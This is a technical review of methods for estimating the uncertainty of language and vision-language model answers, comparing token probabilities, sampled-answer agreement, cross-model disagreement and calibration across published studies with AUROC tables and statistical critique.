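Sequence probability was clearly better than Deg for Qwen3-4B and much worse for both Llama models. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested a Llama 3.2 model of the same size as the one in the last row, on the same dataset, and found an AUROC of 0.841 for sequence probability, where Ou and colleagues found 0.597. The agreement scores were much closer, at 0.793 and 0.836. Differences in the prompts, model version or marking of answers could explain this. Sequence probability is sensitive to wording, so a prompt that lets the model answer in full sentences could make it much less reliable with little effect on agreement in meaning. For users who can't test both methods on their own questions, agreement is probably the better choice for free text, and token probabilities for answers in a fixed short format.

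Ou and colleagues also repeated the tests with reasoning. Across models and datasets, ranking performance improved by 16.3% for methods that use several samples and by 9.5% for methods that use one run. For Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, Deg rose from 0.699 to 0.844, while sequence probability rose only from 0.676 to 0.692. Ou and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives the agreement methods more text to compare. The difference is also consistent with a token score describing only the one trace that the model wrote.

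It is doubtful that these results extend to large models. Ou and colleagues included only one, DeepSeek-V3, and had access only to its text, so they couldn't test token probabilities on it. The agreement methods that did best on the small models did poorly on DeepSeek-V3. Deg had an AUROC of 0.573 on TriviaQA and 0.685 on GSM8K. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, its AUROC was 0.415, which is worse than guessing, though with an error of about 0.05.

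### CoCoA: multiplying the two signals

Token probabilities and repeated answers have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. Vashurin and colleagues do this for the one answer that the user will see. Call it $y_*$, and let $s_i$ be its similarity to sampled answer $i$, from 0 to 1. Their method, CoCoA, multiplies the answer's own uncertainty by its average dissimilarity to $M$ other samples:

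$$U_{CoCoA}=-\ln p(y_*\mid x)\;\times\;\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(1-s_i)$$

Length-normalised probability or mean token entropy can replace the first factor. In the bird example, suppose the answer is one digit and similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The answer 7 has a probability of 0.7 and differs from three of the ten samples, so its uncertainty is 0.357 × 0.3, or 0.11. The answer 6 has a probability of 0.1 and differs from nine samples, so its uncertainty is 2.303 × 0.9, or 2.07.

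Semantic entropy would be the same for both answers, because it describes the whole set of samples. Vashurin and colleagues argue that this is a disadvantage when a system judges a particular answer. In their tests, comparing the chosen answer with the samples worked better than averaging the similarity of all pairs, and multiplying the two factors worked better than adding them.

They tested base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. They measured how much the quality of the remaining answers improved as each score rejected up to half of them, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. These are averages over the three models for greedy answers:

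| Method | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.453 | 0.379 | 0.272 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.406 | 0.339 | 0.068 |
| Average similarity of samples | 0.437 | 0.320 | 0.140 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.322 |

The combination helped most in translation, where wording varies a lot but the meaning stays much the same. Vashurin and colleagues' claim that CoCoA is the best method for every task and model applies to its three versions as a family, not to any single version. When the researchers scored the most probable of several samples instead of the greedy answer, CoCoA with sequence probability got 0.529 for Falcon on question answering, well below the 0.627 of plain length-normalised probability. The length-normalised version of CoCoA got 0.647.

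Hobelsberger and colleagues included CoCoA, with ten samples, in their comparison. Its AUROC was about the same as that of sequence probability on three datasets but lower on GSM8K (0.786 versus 0.838). Vashurin and colleagues had warned about this kind of task. A general similarity model can rate two solutions to a mathematics problem as almost identical even when they end in different numbers. CoCoA was still useful for choosing which answers to keep. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 60.8% overall and 87.1% among the 264 of 500 answers that scored above 0.8.

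If all the samples have the same meaning as the chosen answer, CoCoA's second factor is zero. Because CoCoA multiplies its factors, the total uncertainty is then also zero, however improbable the answer's tokens were. CoCoA therefore can't flag an answer that the model gives every time.

### Turning sampled answers into a multiple-choice question

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, combine the signals in a different way. Instead of measuring how much the samples differ, they show them to the model and let it choose:

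1. Generate a greedy answer, which is the one to assess, and sample several more.
2. Group the answers by meaning with an entailment model.
3. Write a multiple-choice question with one option per group, plus "None of the above".
4. Give the question to the same model, and read the probability of the letter for the greedy answer's group.

For the capital of Australia, the options would be Sydney, Canberra and "None of the above". The model might have answered Sydney in seven of ten runs and still give that option a probability of only 0.35 when Canberra is also listed. The samples only supply the options, and the size of each group doesn't affect the score. The confidence comes from a one-letter answer, so different wordings don't split the probability.

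Cao and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using eight extra samples per question. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models, including results for two versions of the method that each leave out one step. The version without sampling just prompts the model to judge whether its single answer is true.

| Version | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
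| Full method | 0.924–0.940 | 0.821–0.853 |
| Without grouping | 0.874–0.914 | 0.741–0.787 |
| Without sampling | 0.737–0.890 | 0.609–0.799 |

The full method did better than either reduced version for every model. Grouping matters because, without it, two options with the same meaning would split the probability. The benefit of sampling was largest for the Gemma models. For Gemma-3-12B, AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.737 when the model was given only its own answer and 0.930 when it was also given the alternatives.

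The method also improved calibration. Its Brier scores on TriviaQA ranged from 0.072 to 0.118, compared with 0.094 to 0.158 for a rescaled semantic entropy and 0.167 to 0.240 for sequence probability. Cao and colleagues also found that two extra samples were enough for competitive results with Qwen2.5-32B, while some of the other sampling methods needed up to sixteen. This makes sense if the samples are mainly used to find a plausible rival answer, since a strong rival will often appear in the first few runs.

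An alternative answer that the model never generates can't become an option, and a model that is highly confident in a wrong answer may choose it again regardless of the other options. The "None of the above" option lets the model reject every listed answer, but this helps only if the model is somewhat uncertain about the wrong one.

Cao and colleagues note that the method doesn't work directly with many closed models, because it needs the probability of the option letter. A user can instead estimate that probability by asking the model the multiple-choice question repeatedly at temperature 1 and counting how often it gives each letter, since the final answer is a single token without reasoning. At a probability of 0.7, a standard error of 0.05 again takes 84 runs. Each run produces only one token, but the provider charges for reading the question every time, which removes most of the method's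 cost advantage.

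## Whether agreement indicates a correct answer

An agreement score describes a model's answer distribution, but most users want to know whether the answer is right. The argument for treating agreement as evidence of correctness has two premises:

1. Runs that reason correctly arrive at the same answer.
2. Runs that reason incorrectly arrive at different answers.

If both are true, an answer that keeps coming up is probably correct. This would explain the correlation between agreement and accuracy that Wang and colleagues noticed on GSM8K.

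The premise that correct reasoning leads to matching answers is nearly true by definition if the question has one right answer and the program recognises it in every wording. It fails for questions with several valid answers. Good answers then look doubtful, which wastes effort but doesn't lead anyone to trust a wrong answer.

The premise about incorrect reasoning is much weaker. It fits arithmetic slips, but a model that has learned a false belief, or that misreads a question the same way every time, makes a consistent error, such as answering Sydney in nearly every run. Wrong answers can also agree because there are few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong answers are identical. With four options, two wrong runs match a third of the time even if the model picks at random among the wrong options.

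### Why more samples don't reveal consistent errors

Suppose we run a model repeatedly on 1,000 questions. On 800 of them, it gives the correct answer in 95% of runs. On another 100, it gives the correct answer in 40% of runs and varied wrong answers in the rest. On the last 100, it gives the same wrong answer in 95% of runs.

A single run is right about 80% of the time. With five runs per question, about 697 questions get unanimous answers, of which 619 are known, one is unsure and 77 are misconceptions. Requiring agreement removes nearly all the unsure questions, which raises accuracy to 89%. Accuracy is still 89% with ten runs, because known questions and misconceptions produce the same pattern of agreement, so extra runs can't change the eight-to-one ratio between them.

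Resampling can't change it either, because it uses only the counts of the answers, which look the same for both kinds.

### Three testable statements

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned the premises into three statements about the answers to a question:

- Sim-Correct: a correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than a wrong answer is.
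- Sim-Separate: correct answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other.
- Sim-Any: a correct answer is more similar to all the other answers than a wrong answer is.

Sim-Separate is closest to the original argument, but only Sim-Any is useful in practice, because a user doesn't know which answers are correct.

They tested the statements on eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and text-to-SQL (turning a question into a database query). For each question they sampled 30 answers, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. Their main measure of similarity was the number of distinct words two answers share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two answers combined. On average, all three statements held in all eight datasets, and Sim-Correct held by the widest margin.

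An average over a whole dataset is of little use for judging a single question. Xiao and colleagues therefore split the questions into random groups and counted the groups in which the difference was statistically significant. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Sim-Any needed groups of between five and six questions for the difference to be significant in 60% of them. This result is probably too favourable, because the test treats the 435 pairs formed from thirty answers as independent. Many of those pairs share an answer, so significance is too easy to reach.

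Two other choices also make the statements more likely to hold. Answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5 are more likely to be both wrong and unlike the rest, so some of the effect may come from mixing temperatures. The differences were larger with mixed temperatures than at a fixed 0.25. For question answering and summaries, an answer counted as correct if it shared enough wording with a reference text. Answers that resemble the same text will usually resemble each other, so this scoring method alone can produce agreement among correct answers. The text-to-SQL results are more convincing because a query counted as correct there if it returned the right data.

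If the model never gives a right answer, consistent errors can't count against Sim-Correct because there is no correct answer to compare them with. They do weaken the other two statements when questions are pooled. All three statements also held less strongly for a model fine-tuned on text-to-SQL than for one that only saw examples in its prompt. The researchers suggest that wrong answers vary less after fine-tuning.

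Sim-Any still gives a reasonable confidence score. The average similarity of an answer to the others had a higher AUROC than average token probability on the reading-comprehension dataset CoQA (0.82 vs. 0.75), TriviaQA (0.80 vs. 0.74) and the text-to-SQL dataset Spider (0.74 vs. 0.62).

### How often unanimous answers are wrong

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) measured whether agreement indicates a correct answer. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and sampled five answers per prompt from each model at temperature 0.7. Fifty prompts came from GSM8K, fifty came from MMLU, and thirty asked for text in a certain form, such as a sentence about the weather without digits.

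| Five answers | Cases | Majority answer wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| Split | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

Disagreement is a strong sign that an answer may be wrong, but 40 of the 101 errors occurred without any disagreement. Arana and colleagues attribute these errors to misconceptions that the method, by design, can't detect.

The share of errors that were unanimous is higher for ordinary questions. In the tasks about form, the "answer" was whether the text met the requirement, so the program measured how much correctness itself varied. A user with such a checker could just run it on each answer. The AUROC was 0.963 on these tasks, compared with 0.680 on GSM8K and 0.656 on MMLU. An AUROC that high means that at most two of the 30 errors on these tasks were unanimous. Therefore, at least 38 of the 71 errors on GSM8K and MMLU, more than half, were unanimous.

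When agreement was used to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o made few errors, and the lower end of its 95% interval (0.51 to 0.77) is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The paper's entropy measure unsurprisingly matches semantic entropy, because the two calculations are almost the same when short answers are matched exactly.

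In a further test, the models retried questions with step-by-step reasoning whenever their answers were split. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%, exactly the result expected if every retry were correct and only the 40 unanimous errors remained. The gain is probably overstated, since it is unlikely that every retry was correct. Even with perfect retries, rechecking only split answers would leave those 40 errors uncorrected.

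### Agreement and stated confidence in reasoning models

A model that reasons at length has a chance to correct its slips, so more of its remaining errors may be ones it repeats across samples. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, March 2026) reports some evidence for this. Agreement among gpt-oss-20b's sampled answers was clearly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when the model reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly.

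Their main experiment used three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) and 17 tasks. They ran each model ten times per question and asked for a confidence score with every answer. To estimate how well two, five or eight runs would do, they repeatedly drew that many of the ten without replacement. They averaged the stated confidence of the runs that gave the majority answer, then averaged that figure with the agreement score to get the combined score. The table gives AUROC averaged over models and tasks.

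| Score | Mathematics | Other STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 runs | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 runs | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Agreement over eight runs did only moderately better than asking the model once how confident it was. A score combining agreement with stated confidence did better with two runs than either signal did with eight, in all three fields. This is probably because two runs can only agree or disagree, so most questions get the same agreement score, and stated confidence then separates questions that share a score. The exact weighting of the two signals hardly mattered as long as both were included.

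The reported intervals measure only how much the results change when the program draws different sets from the same ten answers to each question. These sets overlap, so the results vary less than they would with fresh runs. For the mean of eight answers, the spread would be too small by a factor of 2.2. The intervals also leave out uncertainty from the choice of questions.

This matters most in mathematics, where one of the three tasks is a set of 60 competition problems from AIME. With eight runs, the majority answer of gpt-oss-20b was right 98.2% of the time, so its AUROC depends on about one wrong answer. Without AIME, the average AUROC in mathematics is nearly equal for agreement over eight runs (0.742) and stated confidence from one run (0.737). The average for the combined score with two runs falls to 0.816, barely above the 0.812 for stated confidence over eight runs. Combining the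 signals still has a clear advantage in the other two fields.

Agreement predicted correctness least well for Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K. Its AUROC was 0.570 with two runs and only 0.597 with eight, so most of the model's errors must have been fairly consistent. Some of them may be mistakes in the benchmark's official answers, which a good model would contradict every time. The model was right 95.7% of the time, so if 1% of the official answers were wrong, they would account for almost a quarter of its apparent errors.

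On law questions, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than agreement did, with an AUROC of 0.594 compared with 0.668 for eight runs. It also depends on the prompt, and its average on mathematics ranged from 0.676 to 0.738 across six ways of asking for it.

### A comparison of 24 methods

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, June 2026) is a broader comparison of methods that need only a model's output text. It covers four models and four datasets, with 500 questions from each dataset and usually five samples per question at temperature 1. No method was best across all the models and datasets.

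On the three datasets with open-ended answers, the eleven methods based on the spread of answers had average AUROCs between 0.756 and 0.783. Inv-Entropy, which paraphrases the questions and bootstraps the answers, had the lowest AUROC but the best calibration error of the eleven. Wang and Zhang ran it with five wordings of each question instead of the original ten. Averaging stated confidence over five runs gave higher AUROCs, between 0.790 and 0.825 depending on the prompt.

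How agreement compared with a single statement of confidence depended on the model. The table gives some of the AUROCs. In the "one answer" column, the model reasons and then rates its confidence in its answer. In the "several answers" column, it divides 100% among possible answers and "None of the above".

| Model and dataset | Confidence in one answer, 1 run | Confidence in several answers, 1 run | Semantic entropy, 5 runs |
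|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.737 | 0.747 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-30B, TriviaQA | 0.692 | 0.701 | 0.824 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, TriviaQA | 0.735 | 0.802 | 0.728 |
| GPT-5-mini, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.833 | 0.708 |
| GPT-5-mini, CoQA | 0.682 | 0.803 | 0.693 |

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy was clearly better for the two Qwen models, but for GPT-5-mini it was worse than either kind of stated confidence, despite using five times as many runs. GPT-5-mini answered about 88% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, and the gap of 0.125 between the last two columns is probably real. The CoQA results are less certain because there were only about 30 wrong answers.

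The TriviaQA results fit the idea that stronger models make fewer slips, leaving errors that agreement can't detect. But four models aren't enough to establish this, and the pattern doesn't hold on every dataset. On CoQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.792 for DeepSeek-V3.2, well above the 0.668 for confidence in a single answer. Among the more complex methods, Wang and Zhang got the best overall results from hybrids that combined agreement with stated confidence, as Del and colleagues did.

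### Comparing answers from different models

The main way to detect consistent errors is to ask other models, since a misconception that one model repeats in every run may not occur in a model from another company. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) built a measure on this idea in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* (March 2026), Kimia Hamidieh explains that if ChatGPT keeps repeating an answer but Claude or Gemini gives a different one, the user has a reason for doubt that asking ChatGPT again would not provide.

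Let $s_{own}$ be the average similarity among a model's own answers, and $s_{group}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of a group of models. The measure has two parts:

$$U_{own} = 1 - s_{own}, \qquad U_{cross} = s_{own} - s_{group}$$

Their sum, the total uncertainty, is $1 - s_{group}$. Suppose five models are each asked for Australia's capital twice. The model under test and two others answer Sydney both times, and the remaining two answer Canberra. With a similarity of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, $s_{own}$ is 1 and $s_{group}$ is 3/5. The model's own answers show no uncertainty, but the total is 0.4. If all five models answered Sydney, the total would be zero even though the answer is wrong.

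Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, using 100 prompts from each. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five, so both measures used the same number of answers. Averaged over the models, total uncertainty had a higher AUROC on every task:

| Task | One model, 10 answers | Five models, 2 answers each |
|---|---|---|
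| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 0.582 | 0.733 |
| CoQA | 0.659 | 0.800 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.817 |
| GSM8K | 0.617 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.557 |

The HotpotQA gain is the most convincing because each model got 29 to 42 of the 100 questions wrong. On CoQA, each model made only three to seven errors, so the gain there is very uncertain. Total uncertainty did worse in about eight of the 50 combinations of model and task, most notably for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.727 to 0.626. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on those problems, so it may often have been right when the others disagreed with it.

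The measure also identified errors that a model made consistently. Among the 5% of cases where a model's own answers agreed most, the model disagreed with the other models significantly more when it was wrong than when it was right.

Taking more samples from one model didn't have the same effect. In a separate test on TriviaQA, going from five answers to 20 raised the average AUROC only from 0.74 to 0.77, while one answer from each of five models gave 0.89. Using five models also helped in the main results for the same dataset, but the size of the gain is doubtful. With ten answers, it was 0.12 in the separate test and only 0.04 in the main results.

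The other models need to be different from the one being tested, but they don't have to be better. The measure still helped when Qwen2.5-32B was compared with models about a quarter of its size. Copies of the tested model with random noise added to their weights gave smaller gains, presumably because they kept most of its misconceptions.

Models from different companies can share misconceptions too, since they learn from much of the same text. Hamidieh and colleagues list this as a limitation, but they attribute the poor result on TruthfulQA to the variety of valid answers. Shared misconceptions may be another reason, since the questions target false beliefs that are common among people. When a question has several valid answers, models can disagree even though all of them are right. The measure therefore works best when a question has one correct answer that the models express in similar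 ways.

The gains were similar or smaller for larger models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and current models may share more or fewer of their errors.

### Calibrating agreement with labelled questions

An agreement score of 0.9 doesn't mean that an answer has a 90% chance of being right. A user who has questions with known answers can measure what it does mean:

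1. Run the model on the labelled questions, with the same settings and number of runs as in normal use.
2. Sort the questions by agreement score.
3. Calculate the share of correct majority answers at each level, or fit a smooth curve that rises with agreement.
4. Give each new answer the accuracy measured for its agreement score.

In the experiment by Arana and colleagues, unanimous answers were right 90% of the time and split answers 38% of the time, so those would be the calibrated confidences. These confidences account for consistent errors on average, because the labels show how often unanimous answers are wrong.

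A precise estimate requires many labeled questions. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 questions per dataset for tuning. If 40 of these got unanimous answers and 36 of those answers were right, the 95% Wilson interval for the accuracy of unanimous answers would be 77% to 96%. Narrowing the interval to about 90% plus or minus three points would require nearly 400 unanimous answers.

The labelled questions also have to resemble the new ones. Qwen3-4B was right about 26% of the time on HotpotQA and 82% on CoQA, so a curve fitted on one would be badly wrong on the other. Changing the model version, temperature, number of runs or rule for grouping answers can also change the relationship between agreement and accuracy, so the user should measure it again after any such change.

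Labels help little if a method uses them poorly. Even after tuning on 50 labeled questions, semantic entropy had a calibration error of 0.326 for Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA. Ignoring the samples and assigning every answer the accuracy observed on those 50 questions would typically have given an error of only about 0.06, though it would not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Calibration that uses only the agreement score can't identify consistent errors either, because it gives all unanimous answers the same confidence. It needs other information, such as the subject of the question. Wang and Zhang describe a method called APRICOT that trains a separate model to predict confidence from the text of the question and answer. The training targets are the accuracies measured on groups of similar questions. A method like this could lower the confidence assigned to a unanimous answer on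 a subject where the answering model is often consistently wrong, if the labelled questions cover that subject.

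## Answers to questions about images

When a vision-language model answers the same question about a photograph ten times, only the text generation is random. The network turns the image into the same vectors on every run, apart from tiny rounding differences, and every sampled answer starts from them. If the vectors represent two overlapping birds as one, the model may count seven birds in all ten runs when the photograph shows eight, and more runs won't reveal the error.

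### How much variation a fixed image hides

A slightly different crop of the photograph might separate the two birds. Suppose the model answers "7" with probability 0.95 for the original photograph and for half of all similar crops, but with probability 0.25 for the other half. If $p_v$ is the probability for version $v$ of the image and $\bar p$ is the average over versions, the variance of a single answer to a random version splits into two parts:

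$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\mathbb{E}[p_v(1-p_v)]+\mathrm{Var}(p_v)$$

Here $\bar p$ is 0.60 and the total variance is 0.24. The first term, from random text generation, and the second, from the change of image, are each about 0.12. Sampling answers to the original photograph alone would give a variance of only 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The rest of the variance isn't always a sign of error, because a bad crop can hide a bird that the model counted correctly in the original.

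In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question at temperature 0.7 from three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL). One of their datasets, POPE-Adversarial, asks whether an object is in the picture, and its questions are designed to make models report objects that aren't there. Unanimous answers on this dataset were right 90.8% of the time, so about one in eleven was a stable error. This is close to the 9.5% error rate that Arana and colleagues found for unanimous answers to text questions.

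Agreement had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 on POPE-Adversarial, while the probability of the answer token had only 0.53 to 0.55. This gap is suspiciously large, because for a one-word answer without reasoning, agreement is a noisy estimate of the token probability and shouldn't rank answers much better. Perhaps the models wrote more than one word, or the program recorded the probability of the wrong token. PaliGemma's output confidence did far better on two other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.89 on VQAv2, which has general questions about photographs, and 0.86 on TextVQA, which has questions about writing in images.

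Mann and colleagues also tested whether attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives to each part of the image, can identify correct answers. Accuracy depended on the image patches that received the most attention. Masking the top 30% lowered it by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. But the sharpness of the map had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.012), so a map focused on one object is no reason to trust the answer.

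A classifier trained on the models' hidden states did much better on POPE-Adversarial, with an AUROC of 0.956 for LLaVA, 0.971 for Qwen2-VL and 0.738 for PaliGemma. It takes only one run per question, but it needs labelled training questions and access to the model's internals. It also did less well elsewhere, beating output confidence in only seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

### Changing the question or the image

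If the problem is that every run has the same input, an obvious remedy is to change the input. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, did this with the question:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. A smaller model receives the image and that answer, and writes new questions that should lead to the same answer.
3. The first model answers the new questions.
4. The score is the share of new answers that match the original one.

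The smaller model doesn't receive the original question, so many of its questions aren't really rephrasings. For a photograph of a surfer and the answer "water", it wrote "what is the man surfing on?" and "where is the surfboard?". Khan and Fu still found that the score correlated with accuracy on all three of their datasets, though most weakly on AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to fool models.

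Requiring all five new answers to match reduced the number of questions that the model BLIP could answer within a set error limit. On OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, BLIP could answer 25% of all questions with an error rate of at most 20% if it answered those with the highest confidence first. Among questions where all five new answers matched, it could answer 44%, but these made up only about 40% of the dataset, so it could answer about 18% of all questions. On AdVQA, with a 30% error limit, the share fell from 9% of all questions to 4% of those with five matching answers.

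One possible reason is that the new questions come from the model's own answer and can lead it to repeat that answer. For example, "What are the white caps forming?" nearly gives away the answer "waves". BLIP is now obsolete, but this problem would also affect a newer model.

VL-Uncertainty (Ruiyang Zhang, Hu Zhang and Zhedong Zheng, 2024) blurs the image by increasing amounts, has a language model rephrase the question, and computes the semantic entropy of the answers. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested each part separately on a subset of their data. Coverage here means the share of questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 20%.

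| What varies between answers | AUROC | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random text generation only | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Rephrased question | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Blurred image | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Both (VL-Uncertainty) | 0.67 | 0.14 |

None of the changes improved on plain resampling. In the full comparison, VL-Uncertainty and ordinary semantic entropy both had an average AUROC of 0.71 with ten samples. A mild blur may not change a misperception, while a stronger one removes details the model needs, and neither would help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

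A method called VASE compares answers to the original image with answers to a noisy copy, to separate the image's influence on the answers from what the model would guess without it. With a nominal five samples, VASE had an average AUROC of 0.71, against 0.68 for semantic entropy with five. But if VASE takes five answers from each version of the image, it should be compared with semantic entropy with ten samples, and then there is no difference.

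### Agreement and token probabilities when the model reasons

Reasoning about an image changes which uncertainty score works best. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model answered four sets of questions, first directly and then with step-by-step reasoning. The sets were OK-VQA again (general knowledge), MathVista (mathematics problems with diagrams and charts), MMMU-Pro-Vision (difficult exam questions) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (identifying the breed of a cat or dog).

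They measured agreement over ten sampled answers. They also computed several token scores and a self-check score, which is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. Their main measure of quality is the prediction rejection ratio, where 0 again means random rejection and 1 means a perfect ranking. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, first for direct answers and then for answers with reasoning.

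| Dataset | Accuracy | Sequence probability | Self-check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| MathVista | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.473 → 0.557 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

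When the four models answered directly, sequence probability had a higher ratio than agreement in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. When they used reasoning, agreement had the higher ratio in 15 of the 16. Reasoning lowered the ratio for sequence probability in every combination. It raised the ratio for agreement on every dataset except Oxford-IIIT Pet, where the ratio fell for all four models.

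Agreement's poor results on direct answers are unsurprising because most of these answers are only one or two tokens long. The sampling settings also made agreement less informative. For Qwen3-VL-32B, Welch and colleagues used a nucleus threshold of 0.8, so the model gave the same one-token answer every time if that token's probability exceeded 0.8 after the temperature adjustment. Agreement is therefore identical for all of these answers. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, where the answers were single tokens, this model's ratio was 0.059 for agreement and 0.521 for sequence probability.

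Agreement was not always the best score with reasoning either. For Qwen3-VL-32B on MathVista, agreement reached only 0.501, while the self-check reached 0.711 with just one short extra step. On OK-VQA, reasoning lowered the accuracy of all four models. For three of them, sequence probability with direct answers also ranked the answers better than agreement did with reasoning, using a small fraction of the computation. For mathematics, however, reasoning with agreement was clearly the better combination for Qwen3-VL-8B.

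The contrast was even larger for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason without a special prompt. On MathVista, its ratio was 0.011 for sequence probability, which is almost random, and 0.767 for agreement. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, however, averaging the negative log-probabilities of the ten sampled answers gave a higher ratio (0.556) than agreement did (0.455).

Reasoning also reduced agreement's calibration error in all 16 combinations, but it did not always make the scores well calibrated. For Gemma3-4B on MMMU-Pro-Vision, the error was still 0.542 because the model was right only about 20% of the time, yet its sampled answers often agreed.

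### Why reasoning weakens token probabilities

Welch and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call implicit answer conditioning. The answer tokens mostly repeat a conclusion that the model has already reached in its reasoning trace, so their probability is high whether or not the conclusion is right. In one example, a model concluded that a length was 3 inches when it was 2. The probability of its answer rose as the trace approached this conclusion, and ended higher than it was without any reasoning.

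The length of the trace doesn't seem to be the cause, because longer traces went with lower confidence. This evidence is only suggestive, since harder questions may lead to both longer traces and lower confidence. The number of times the final answer appears in the trace is a better clue. More appearances went with higher token probabilities, even among wrong answers, but had almost no relationship with agreement or the self-check.

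On MathVista, the probability of the final answer rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers as the trace went on. This explains the overconfidence but not the poor ranking, because a uniform increase wouldn't change the order. The ranking probably gets worse because many probabilities end up close to 1, where the remaining differences have little to do with whether the answer is right.

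To test the explanation directly, Welch and colleagues masked every exact mention of the final answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's finished traces and recalculated the probability of the same answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens. They used only questions where the trace contained the answer, which left 3,900 for OK-VQA. The table gives the rejection ratio for sequence probability.

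| Condition | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Reasoning with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

The OK-VQA result strongly supports the mechanism. Masking the answer recovered nearly all of the lost ranking quality, while masking random tokens recovered little, and the answers stayed the same in every version with reasoning. On MathVista, masking the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss. A mathematical trace can imply its result without stating it. For example, masking the 25 in "60 − 35 = 25" still leaves the subtraction.

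Masking might also be useful as an uncertainty score, since it needs only one trace and a little extra computation. Its ratio of 0.475 on OK-VQA is about the same as the 0.478 for ten-sample agreement, although the two figures come from different sets of questions. The MathVista result suggests that masking wouldn't work for calculations.

In another experiment on 200 MathVista questions, the model had to reason and answer again in the same conversation, with its earlier answers still visible. After one round, the probability of its answer was close to 1. This is another reason to use separate runs for repeated answers.

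### Short answers, long answers and larger models

Seifi and colleagues compared uncertainty methods on twelve InternVL and Qwen-VL models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They grouped six sets of questions by answer length. The next table gives the average AUROC and the number of model passes per question, including the one that produces the answer.

| Method | Cost | Short | One sentence | Long |
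|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Self-check | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

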